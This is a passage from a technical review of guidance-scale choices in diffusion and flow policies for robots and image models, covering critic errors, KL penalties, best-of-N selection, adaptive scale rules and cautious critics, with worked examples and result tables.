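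*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) appears to find the opposite, that a KL penalty does work. It leaves the image model unchanged and optimises its starting noise. An earlier method limits how far that noise can move, but nearby noises can produce very different images. When the reward was darkness, that method produced almost black pictures without the white cat the prompt asked for. *MIRA* instead penalises an approximate KL divergence between the finished images and the original model's, which kept the cat. In a separate test with an aesthetic score as the reward, people preferred *MIRA*'s images in 80% of comparisons.

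The penalised images also had lower estimated rewards, and strengthening the penalty lowered these estimates further while improving the match to the prompt. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a penalty can stop the optimisation before the estimated reward becomes misleading but can't make a higher estimate trustworthy.

A penalty for departing from the original model also has to be strong enough. In *When Anchors Shift the Target*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same penalty in all the methods they compared for training an image model. With two of the three older methods, image quality still collapsed on at least one task, so they had to use a checkpoint from before the collapse.

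### Falls without a critic to exploit

Performance can also fall when guidance doesn't use a critic. In the planner from Zhang and colleagues, a flow model proposes a subgoal, which is a state the robot should reach a fixed number of steps later. Classifier-free guidance pulls the proposal towards subgoals that fit the final goal. A separate low-level policy then chooses actions to reach the subgoal. Zhang and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the scale. They measured how far the subgoals lay from the training data, what share were valid states, and what share were both valid and reached:

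| Task | ρ | Distance from data | Valid | Valid and reached | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant ant maze | 1 | 1.6 | 100% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| Giant ant maze | 3 | 1.7 | 100% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| Giant ant maze | 5 | 1.8 | 98.8% | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| Giant ant maze | 10 | 2.1 | 96.9% | 40.6% | 27.0% |
| Scene manipulation | 1 | 1.8 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 35.6% |
| Scene manipulation | 3 | 2.0 | 96.5% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
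| Scene manipulation | 5 | 2.4 | 94.5% | 86.6% | 62.6% |
| Scene manipulation | 10 | 3.7 | 84.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% |

As guidance gets stronger, success rises and then falls in both tasks, but the share of subgoals reached falls from the start. Up to a point, stronger guidance still helps because the subgoals lie in a better direction, even though the robot reaches fewer of them. At ρ = 10 in the maze, 97% of the subgoals were still valid, but the robot reached only 41%. Most of the subgoals it missed were therefore valid states that the low-level policy couldn't reach.

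More than one explanation fits these measurements. Classifier-free samplers depart from the tilted distribution when ρ is above 1, so the sampler may have placed the subgoals too far out. The low-level policy, which was trained with a critic, may also have had too few examples of reaching such subgoals.

The Gaussian problem from Dandapanthula and Boffi isolates the sampler's contribution, because its reward, −(a − a*)², is exact. Suppose the best action lies three standard deviations from the operators' average, with σ = 1. The expected rewards at three scales are:

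| ρ | Tilted policy | Single-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.33 | −0.19 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.38 |

The tilted policy improves with each increase in ρ, but single-sample guidance gets worse between ρ = 1 and ρ = 2 because it overshoots the best action. At ρ = 1, single-sample guidance does better than the tilted policy, so a distorted sampler can also help. An exact sampler for every case is unlikely, since Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

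### Small deviations and lost variety

Each action also affects which state the robot sees next. If the robot faces the three-action choice 20 times in an episode at ρ = 1, it takes the overrated action at least once in 71% of episodes, compared with 18% for the operators. If that action does lasting damage, such as knocking the block off the table, the best scale for the whole episode may be well below the 1.2 that was best for a single choice.

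KL divergence adds up in the same way. At ρ = 1, each of these choices has a KL divergence of only 0.12, but a hundred of them add up to 12. A typical guided episode is then more than 100,000 times as likely under the guided policy as under the operators' policy. The robot can end up in an unfamiliar state without taking any extreme action, and both the critic and the imitation policy have little training data for such states.

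The unreached subgoals in the maze are the closest evidence for this mechanism, but they don't separate it from other possible causes. The D4RL mazes suggested that long tasks also have an opposing effect that favors stronger guidance, because the occasional wrong turns of a weakly guided policy add up too.

Showing that guidance reduces variety is easier than showing that the lost variety hurts performance. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that guidance with a deterministic sampler lowers the entropy of samples from Gaussian mixtures. Lower entropy alone need not reduce the return, because if the robot can observe everything that matters, some deterministic policy is always among the best.

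Losing variety hurts performance when the robot can't see something that affects which action will work. Suppose an obstacle closes one of the two routes around the block, and the camera can't see which. A robot that picks a route at random on each attempt gets through within four attempts 94% of the time. If guidance makes it take the same route every time, it gets through only half the time, however often it tries. A guided policy with little variety also gives best-of-N fewer distinct candidates to choose from. How much either effect contributes to the published declines is unknown.

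### Does performance have to fall?

Some sweeps show no decline. In the simple control tasks from Qi and colleagues, returns were still improving at a scale of 20, and for one of the D4RL logs the largest scale tested was the best. *PPGuide* (2026) improved a robot policy across a range of guidance strengths, but performance eventually worsened as guidance grew stronger. Zhou and colleagues found that in most of their environments, more guidance helped greatly before too much hurt.

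The three-action example explains how both outcomes are possible. If the critic correctly ranks all the actions the policy can produce, a larger scale can't make the ideal policy worse in a single decision. Ranking only the best action correctly isn't enough, as the version with a fourth action showed. A fully correct ranking is more plausible in a simple task with a few discrete actions, all common in the data, than in controlling a humanoid robot, where Qi and colleagues saw a sharp drop.

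A curve may also keep rising only because the sweep ended too early. A sweep of the wrong critic that stopped at ρ = 1 would show only improvement. A flat curve may come from a bounded weight that has saturated, so that stronger guidance hardly changes the ideal policy.

A guidance scale that works well for one network may not work for another. Before Cao and colleagues trained their image model, classifier-free guidance scales of 4.5 and 6 gave almost the same preference scores, 9.96 and 10.04. During training, performance at 6 dropped sharply after 150 steps, while performance at 4.5 remained stable.

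For any real network, some guidance scale is probably too large. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that any error in the learned score can move samples away from the data if the scale is large enough. But the scale at which this happens may be far higher than a designer would want to use.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

The return at each scale isn't enough to identify the cause of a decline. These tests change or measure one part of the system at a time:

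| Test at each scale | Result that points to a cause |
|---|---|
| Take one guided action, continue with the policy whose values the critic estimates, and compare the actual return with the critic's estimate | A gap that widens with the scale points to critic error. An estimate that itself falls points to the sampler |
| Guide with values measured in a simulator instead of the critic's | If the decline disappears, the critic caused it |
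| Draw many unguided actions and choose among them with probabilities proportional to w^ρ | If the decline disappears, the guided sampler distorted the policy or left the data |
| Measure the distance from the guided actions to the nearest logged actions in similar states | Large distances point to out-of-distribution actions |
| Compare one guided action followed by the unguided policy with a fully guided episode | If only the full episode does badly, either deviations add up or the critic's values are out of date |
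| Measure the distance from the visited states to the nearest logged states | Distances that grow during the episode point to unfamiliar states. Small distances suggest out-of-date values |
| Keep the average guided action but restore some of the lost spread | If the return recovers, the loss of variety mattered |

Reweighting unguided actions is practical only at small guidance scales, because at large scales a few rare samples determine the result. Restoring the actions' spread works only when they form a single cluster, because averaging two routes around the block gives a path straight into it.

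A designer can do some of these tests without running the robot, by sampling actions in logged states and measuring their critic values, distance from the data and variety. The other tests need a simulator or trials on the robot. D4RL and OGBench run in simulation, so researchers could run every test on the networks from the published sweeps.

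## Can the scale be adapted, or its damage limited?

Most of the methods so far apply one guidance scale in every state and at every denoising step. Schedules such as damping vary the scale to correct the sampler, but they don't check whether the critic is right. More recent work learns the scale, switches guidance on only when a test is met, selects among finished actions, or trains more cautious critics. Some of these scales don't multiply a reward signal, so it matters what each method guides towards.

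### Learning the scale from the critic

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, mix two diffusion policies with the classifier-free formula:

v = (1−ρ)·v_explore + ρ·v_exploit

The exploring policy trains first, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and is then frozen. The exploiting policy learns the actual task by trial and error. The scale, ρ, lies between 0 and 1, so the sampler never extrapolates beyond the two policies. The robot uses the mixture only to collect experience. In tests, it uses the exploiting policy alone, at ρ = 1.

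The best mixture may change during training, so Ding and colleagues adjust ρ throughout. They look for the ρ whose actions the critic rates highest on average, while keeping the mixture at least a set distance from the exploiting policy. To calculate that distance, they take the difference between the two samplers' average next actions at each denoising step, square it, divide it by twice the step's noise variance, and add up the results. The algorithm tries neighbouring values of ρ on the same states with the same random noise, and a penalty pushes ρ back whenever the distance falls below the minimum.

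A minimum distance suits a robot that is still collecting data, because it keeps the robot exploring, and new experience can correct a wrong critic. An offline learner gets no new experience, so it would need a maximum distance from the behaviour policy instead. Since the critic's estimate tends to rise with the scale, the rule would pick the largest scale within the limit, and choosing the limit would amount to choosing the scale.

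On five simulated locomotion tasks, the mixture improved the average return of both algorithms Ding and colleagues started from. With the stronger one, the return on HalfCheetah rose from 11,166 to 12,990, although the standard deviation across five runs was 5,076 before and 1,993 after. They compared adaptive and fixed scales only on HalfCheetah, where the adaptive rule beat fixed values of 0.8 and 0.98. Most of the evidence therefore supports using a separate exploring policy, and little of it tests whether adapting ρ helps.

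The rule also still needs tuning. Ding and colleagues set the minimum distance by measuring it at a reference scale they pick by hand. They acknowledge that the best scale varies substantially between tasks and that tuning for each task can still beat the rule. Training took 6% longer per step with one algorithm and 21% longer with the other, not counting 100,000 steps of practice for the exploring policy.

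Averaging the two policies' finished actions, with a weight of 0.8 on the exploiting policy, gave a HalfCheetah return of only 4,078, probably because the average of two good actions can be a bad one.

### Learning the scale from measured scores

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, guide a driving policy towards its own written reasoning. The model first writes a short text about what the car should do, and a flow-matching network then uses that text to generate a path. The text can be wrong. In one example, it describes a lane change that isn't available in the scene, and the planned path follows it. The text is the condition in classifier-free guidance, so it has no effect at a scale of 0, and a scale of 1 gives the original model.

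Seo and Joa choose a separate scale for each denoising step. Their training procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the starting noise, so that the same scales always produce the same path.
2. At each denoising step, try every allowed scale for that step only, then finish the path with the current rule.
3. Score each finished path by its distance from what the human driver did, or by human ratings where these exist.
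4. Train small networks to predict how much each scale improves the score over a reference scale, minus a charge for departing from the reference.
5. Repeat with the improved rule.

With seven scales and ten denoising steps, each training scene needs 70 trial paths and 385 sampling steps, compared with ten steps for a single path. This is feasible because a path can be scored without driving the car. Unlike an ordinary critic, which learns partly from its own estimates of later value, these networks learn only from measured scores, though they can still be wrong about new scenes.

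On 358 held-out scenes from a simulator built from real drives, the learned rule reduced the distance from the human driver's path by 16.5% compared with the original model. The best fixed scale, 0.5, reduced it by 10.3%. When the policy drove the simulated car with the learned rule, it completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 254 at the fixed scale and 252 for the original model. The gain of 10 scenes over the original model is only a little more than one standard error if the runs are independent, though using the same scenes makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

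On recorded drives from Waymo, the average human-based rating was 8.30 with the learned rule and 8.24 with the best fixed scale, here 0.75. A version that picked one scale for the whole scene scored 0.09 lower than the step-by-step rule. Part of that gap may be because the simpler version received only features of the text and the driving command.

### A gate with a tolerated error rate

In Sun and Cheng (2026), *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, guidance pulls towards actions with high estimated advantages, but only as evidence builds up during denoising. The diffusion model has two outputs. One learns from all logged actions, and the other learns only from the 20% with the highest advantages according to a critic. At each step they define two Gaussians for the next noisy action, with means m_all and m_good and the same variance σ². The sampler draws the next noisy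 action, a, and calculates which Gaussian explains it better:

ℓ = (‖a − m_all‖² − ‖a − m_good‖²) / (2σ²)

If the means are 0 and 1 and σ = 1, a draw of 0.9 contributes 0.4 and a draw of 0.2 contributes −0.3. The running total L is a log likelihood ratio, and it sets the scale for the next step:

ρ = sigmoid((L − τ)/c)

where c controls how sharply the gate opens. The scale stays between 0 and 1, and it only becomes large once the sample already resembles the good actions.

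Sun and Cheng set the threshold τ by running the sampler on held-out states and choosing the value that L exceeds in a fraction α of runs. The designer picks α, and Sun and Cheng tried values from 0.1% to 20%. They interpret α as a false-alarm rate, the chance that the gate opens for an action that belongs to the ordinary data, not as the chance of a bad action. With 5,000 calibration runs, their guarantee at 95% confidence allows the true rate to be up to 1.9 percentage points above α, which is too loose to distinguish a setting of 0.1% from one of 1%.

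Calibration uses the same gated sampler that later controls the robot. If the robot visits states similar to those used in calibration, only about a fraction α of its actions will end above the threshold, however much room for improvement there is. Even at α = 20%, the gate ends more than half open for only about one action in five. This probably explains why the gate alone is so conservative in the results below. They show raw returns, with the share of out-of-distribution actions in brackets. An action counts as out-of-distribution if it lies unusually far from the logged actions in similar states.

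| Log | Gate alone | Critic's gradient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 329 (1.8%) | 363 (6.3%) | 366 (6.7%) |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 558 (1.1%) | 598 (13.1%) | 615 (13.9%) |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 315 (0.4%) | 373 (3.8%) | 375 (3.9%) |
| Hopper, medium | 744 (9.2%) | 1,176 (9.3%) | 1,197 (11.3%) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,526 (3.6%) | 4,404 (5.1%) | 4,452 (5.0%) |
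| Walker2d, medium | 568 (10.8%) | 2,282 (5.3%) | 2,448 (4.9%) |

The gate alone had the lowest return on every log, and on one of them it also produced the most out-of-distribution actions. Combining it with the critic's gradient gave the highest returns, but each lead over the gradient alone is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. Sun and Cheng also picked the combination's best result from 25 settings and the gradient's from five. At these settings, chosen to maximise return, the combination mostly loses the gate's low rate of out-of-distribution actions. However, they report a better trade-off for the gate on Hopper and Walker2d when they compare whole sweeps.

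### Guiding only some of the time

*PPGuide* steers a robot away from actions that tend to precede failure. The unguided policy makes many attempts, each labelled a success or a failure. A network learns to predict the label from the whole attempt, and its attention weights show which chunks of actions mattered most to the prediction. A classifier then learns to recognise chunks linked to success and chunks linked to failure.

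The classifier's gradient pulls the sampler towards the first group and pushes it away from the second with a much larger scale. The pull is weaker because an action linked to success, such as the final grasp, is often useful only at one moment, so pulling towards it all the time can destabilise the policy.

To save computation, *PPGuide* applies guidance only at every other denoising step. Averaged over eight simulated tasks and two versions of the base policy, the success rate was 48.0% without guidance, 53.8% with guidance at every step and 53.3% with guidance at alternate steps. Both guided versions used the same scale, so the alternating one applied about half the total guidance. Because this barely changed the success rate, success probably depends only weakly on the scale in this range. The schedule doesn't respond to the state or to signs that guidance is going wrong, and the scale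 still needs tuning for each task.

The same classifier also helped policies trained for much longer than those that made the labelled attempts. Across four such policies, the average success rate rose from 59.5% to 67% on one task and from 64% to 71.5% on another. The method needs some successes to learn from, so it can't rescue a policy that almost always fails.

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) guides the robot back towards states from human demonstrations, switching guidance on and off according to the robot's situation. A learned dynamics model predicts where the proposed actions would lead, and the method measures how far that predicted state is from the demonstrated states for the current phase of the task. Guidance acts only when this distance lies between two thresholds, which come from the distances seen in the demonstrations. It is off below the lower threshold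 because the robot doesn't need help, and off above the upper one because the dynamics model's predictions are unreliable there.

Most critic-guided samplers have no upper threshold beyond which guidance stops, so they keep applying it where the critic's estimates are least reliable. However, such a threshold leaves a robot that has drifted too far without guidance.

Lin and colleagues then retrain the policy on the guided attempts that succeeded, and can repeat the cycle. On four simulated tasks, this raised the success rate by a factor of 1.3 to 7.7. Guided attempts were more useful for retraining than the same amount of unguided data. The gains come from guidance and retraining together, so they don't measure the value of the thresholds alone.

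### Guide, then select

A robot can also generate several guided actions and execute the one that the critic rates highest. *Diffusion-DICE* (2024) introduced this "guide-then-select" approach to diffusion policies. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the best of 4 unguided actions did worse than a single action from Q-Guided Flow, while the best of 16 did slightly better. The best of 4 guided actions matched the best of 16 unguided ones. With ten denoising steps, 16 unguided actions need 160 evaluations of the velocity network, while 4 guided actions need 40 evaluations and 40 critic gradients.

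Best-of-N without guidance has a built-in limit on how far it departs from the data. Let F be the share of unguided actions that the critic rates below a given action. That action wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all have lower ratings, so its density after selection is

π(a) = μ(a) · N · F^(N−1)

The log of π/μ is therefore log N + (N − 1)·log F. For the winning action, log F averages −1/N, which gives

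KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence is at most 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16, and it is lower when ratings are tied. Since F can't exceed 1, no action can be more than N times as likely as it was under μ. With N = 16, the one-in-a-million wild swing has at most a 16-in-a-million chance, even if the critic rates it at a million. Under exponential tilting at ρ = 5, its chance was more than 99.9%.

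The limit doesn't stop best-of-N from exploiting a bad critic when N is large. In the earlier three-action example, the critic rates the rarest action at 2 when it is really worth −1:

| N | Chance of the overrated action | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 1.92 | −0.85 |

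The true reward peaks at N = 17 and then falls, while the estimate keeps rising. The peak of 0.52 is well above the 0.14 that exponential tilting reached with the same critic. Best-of-N uses only the order of the ratings, so how much the critic overrates the rare action doesn't matter.

Guiding the candidates first weakens this protection, because the limit then applies to the distance from the guided policy instead of the behaviour policy. If guidance makes the wild swing 1,000 times more likely, choosing among 16 candidates can make it up to 16,000 times more likely than under the behaviour policy. The same critic guides and selects the candidates, so selection can discard poor samples but can't correct for the critic overrating an action.

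### More cautious critics

Another approach is to lower the ratings of doubtful actions before guidance can exploit them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Actor-Critic*, train ten critics with different starting weights and use how much they disagree as a sign of uncertainty. Their lower confidence bound is

Q_low = mean rating − κ · standard deviation

where κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five critics rate the overrated action at 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 2, so κ = 0.5 lowers the rating to 1. At that rating, increasing the guidance scale would no longer reduce the true reward in the three-action example. But if all five critics gave it a rating close to 2, the bound would hardly change anything. Critics that learn from the same log can easily share the same mistake.

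Fang and colleagues use the lower bound only to train the critics, where it reduces the estimated value of the next state. The guidance term uses the gradient of the critics' mean rating, and the final choice among ten sampled actions also uses the mean. The bound therefore discourages actions that lead to states where the critics disagree, but it doesn't directly correct the rating of an unlogged action in the current state.

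Their method also builds guidance into the policy during training, so its strength can't be changed afterwards. One option sets that strength automatically by putting more weight on imitation whenever the policy's error at predicting the noise in logged actions exceeds a threshold. This rule depends on fidelity to the log rather than the critic's ratings, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

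The method averaged 92.9 on D4RL locomotion and 76.7 on the mazes, though the policy design and the selection step also contribute to these scores. In separate tests, using five or more critics gave similar results, while using two did worse on some tasks. When Fang and colleagues removed the factor that weakens guidance as the noise falls, the locomotion average dropped to 91.0, mostly because of one Walker2d dataset.

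DOSER, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses diffusion models to detect out-of-distribution actions. It adds noise to an action, then tries to restore the original with a model trained on logged actions. A large error suggests that the action is unlike those in the log. The cutoff is a percentile of the errors on logged actions. At the 95th percentile, for example, the detector also flags 5% of the logged actions.

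DOSER penalises only some flagged actions. A dynamics model predicts the state each flagged action would lead to, and a second detector checks whether that state resembles the log. DOSER treats the action as beneficial if the state passes this check and has an estimated value at least as high as that of the state reached by the best of ten imitated actions. Training then moves the action's rating towards the best imitated action's rating plus a constant multiple of the difference between the two states' values. For all other flagged actions, training moves the rating towards the lowest possible return.

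Suppose the constant is 1, going left has a rating of 8, and the wild swing leads to a familiar state worth 1 more than the state after going left. DOSER then pulls the swing's rating from 12 towards 9. If the swing instead leads to an unfamiliar state and the lowest possible return is 0, DOSER pulls the rating towards 0.

This check is useful because the log provides better evidence for the value of a familiar state than for that of an unfamiliar action. However, the dynamics model was trained on the same log, so its predictions for untried actions are also uncertain. The comparison also leaves out any reward from the action itself.

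Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially on logs of poor behaviour, but their method requires training two diffusion models and a dynamics model. They use the corrected critic to train an ordinary policy network, so their experiments don't show whether that critic would allow a larger guidance scale.

### Relying on the critic, or on outside evidence

A rule that sets the scale from the critic's ratings can't detect errors in those ratings. In the three-action example, a rule that maximises the estimated reward with a KL divergence of at most 0.92 will choose ρ = 2, which does worse than plain imitation. A tighter limit would reduce the damage, but the designer can't tell from the ratings that one is needed.

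The methods differ in how much evidence they use beyond the critic's ratings:

| Method | What guidance pulls towards | Evidence beyond the critic | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG-Policy, from Ding and colleagues | The policy trained on reward, and away from the exploring one | New experience during training | Simulation |
| Step-by-step scales, from Seo and Joa | The model's written reasoning | Recorded drives and human ratings | Simulation and recorded drives |
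| Likelihood-ratio gate, from Sun and Cheng | Actions with high estimated advantages | None | Simulation |
| *PPGuide* | Actions linked to success, and away from those linked to failure | Success or failure of each attempt | Simulation |
| ReGuide, from Lin and colleagues | States from human demonstrations | Demonstrations and successful attempts | Simulation |
| Q-Guided Flow with best-of-N, from Zhou and colleagues | Actions with high critic ratings | None | Simulation |
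| Diffusion Actor-Critic, from Fang and colleagues | Actions with high critic ratings | None, apart from disagreement among critics | Simulation |
| DOSER, from Wang and colleagues | No guidance during sampling | Logged transitions, through a dynamics model | Simulation |

No outside evidence supports the likelihood-ratio gate, but its labels limit the effect of a wrong rating. If the two highest-rated of the three actions get the good label, imitating only those two picks the overrated action 10% of the time and earns 0.8. Both figures would be the same if the critic rated that action at 200 instead of 2.

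Outside evidence helps only if it measures what the designer wants. A path can be close to a human driver's and still be unsafe, and *PPGuide*'s classifier can learn features that coincided with failure in the labelled attempts but didn't cause it. A sampler can also exploit errors in a classifier or dynamics model trained on real outcomes, just as it can exploit errors in a critic.
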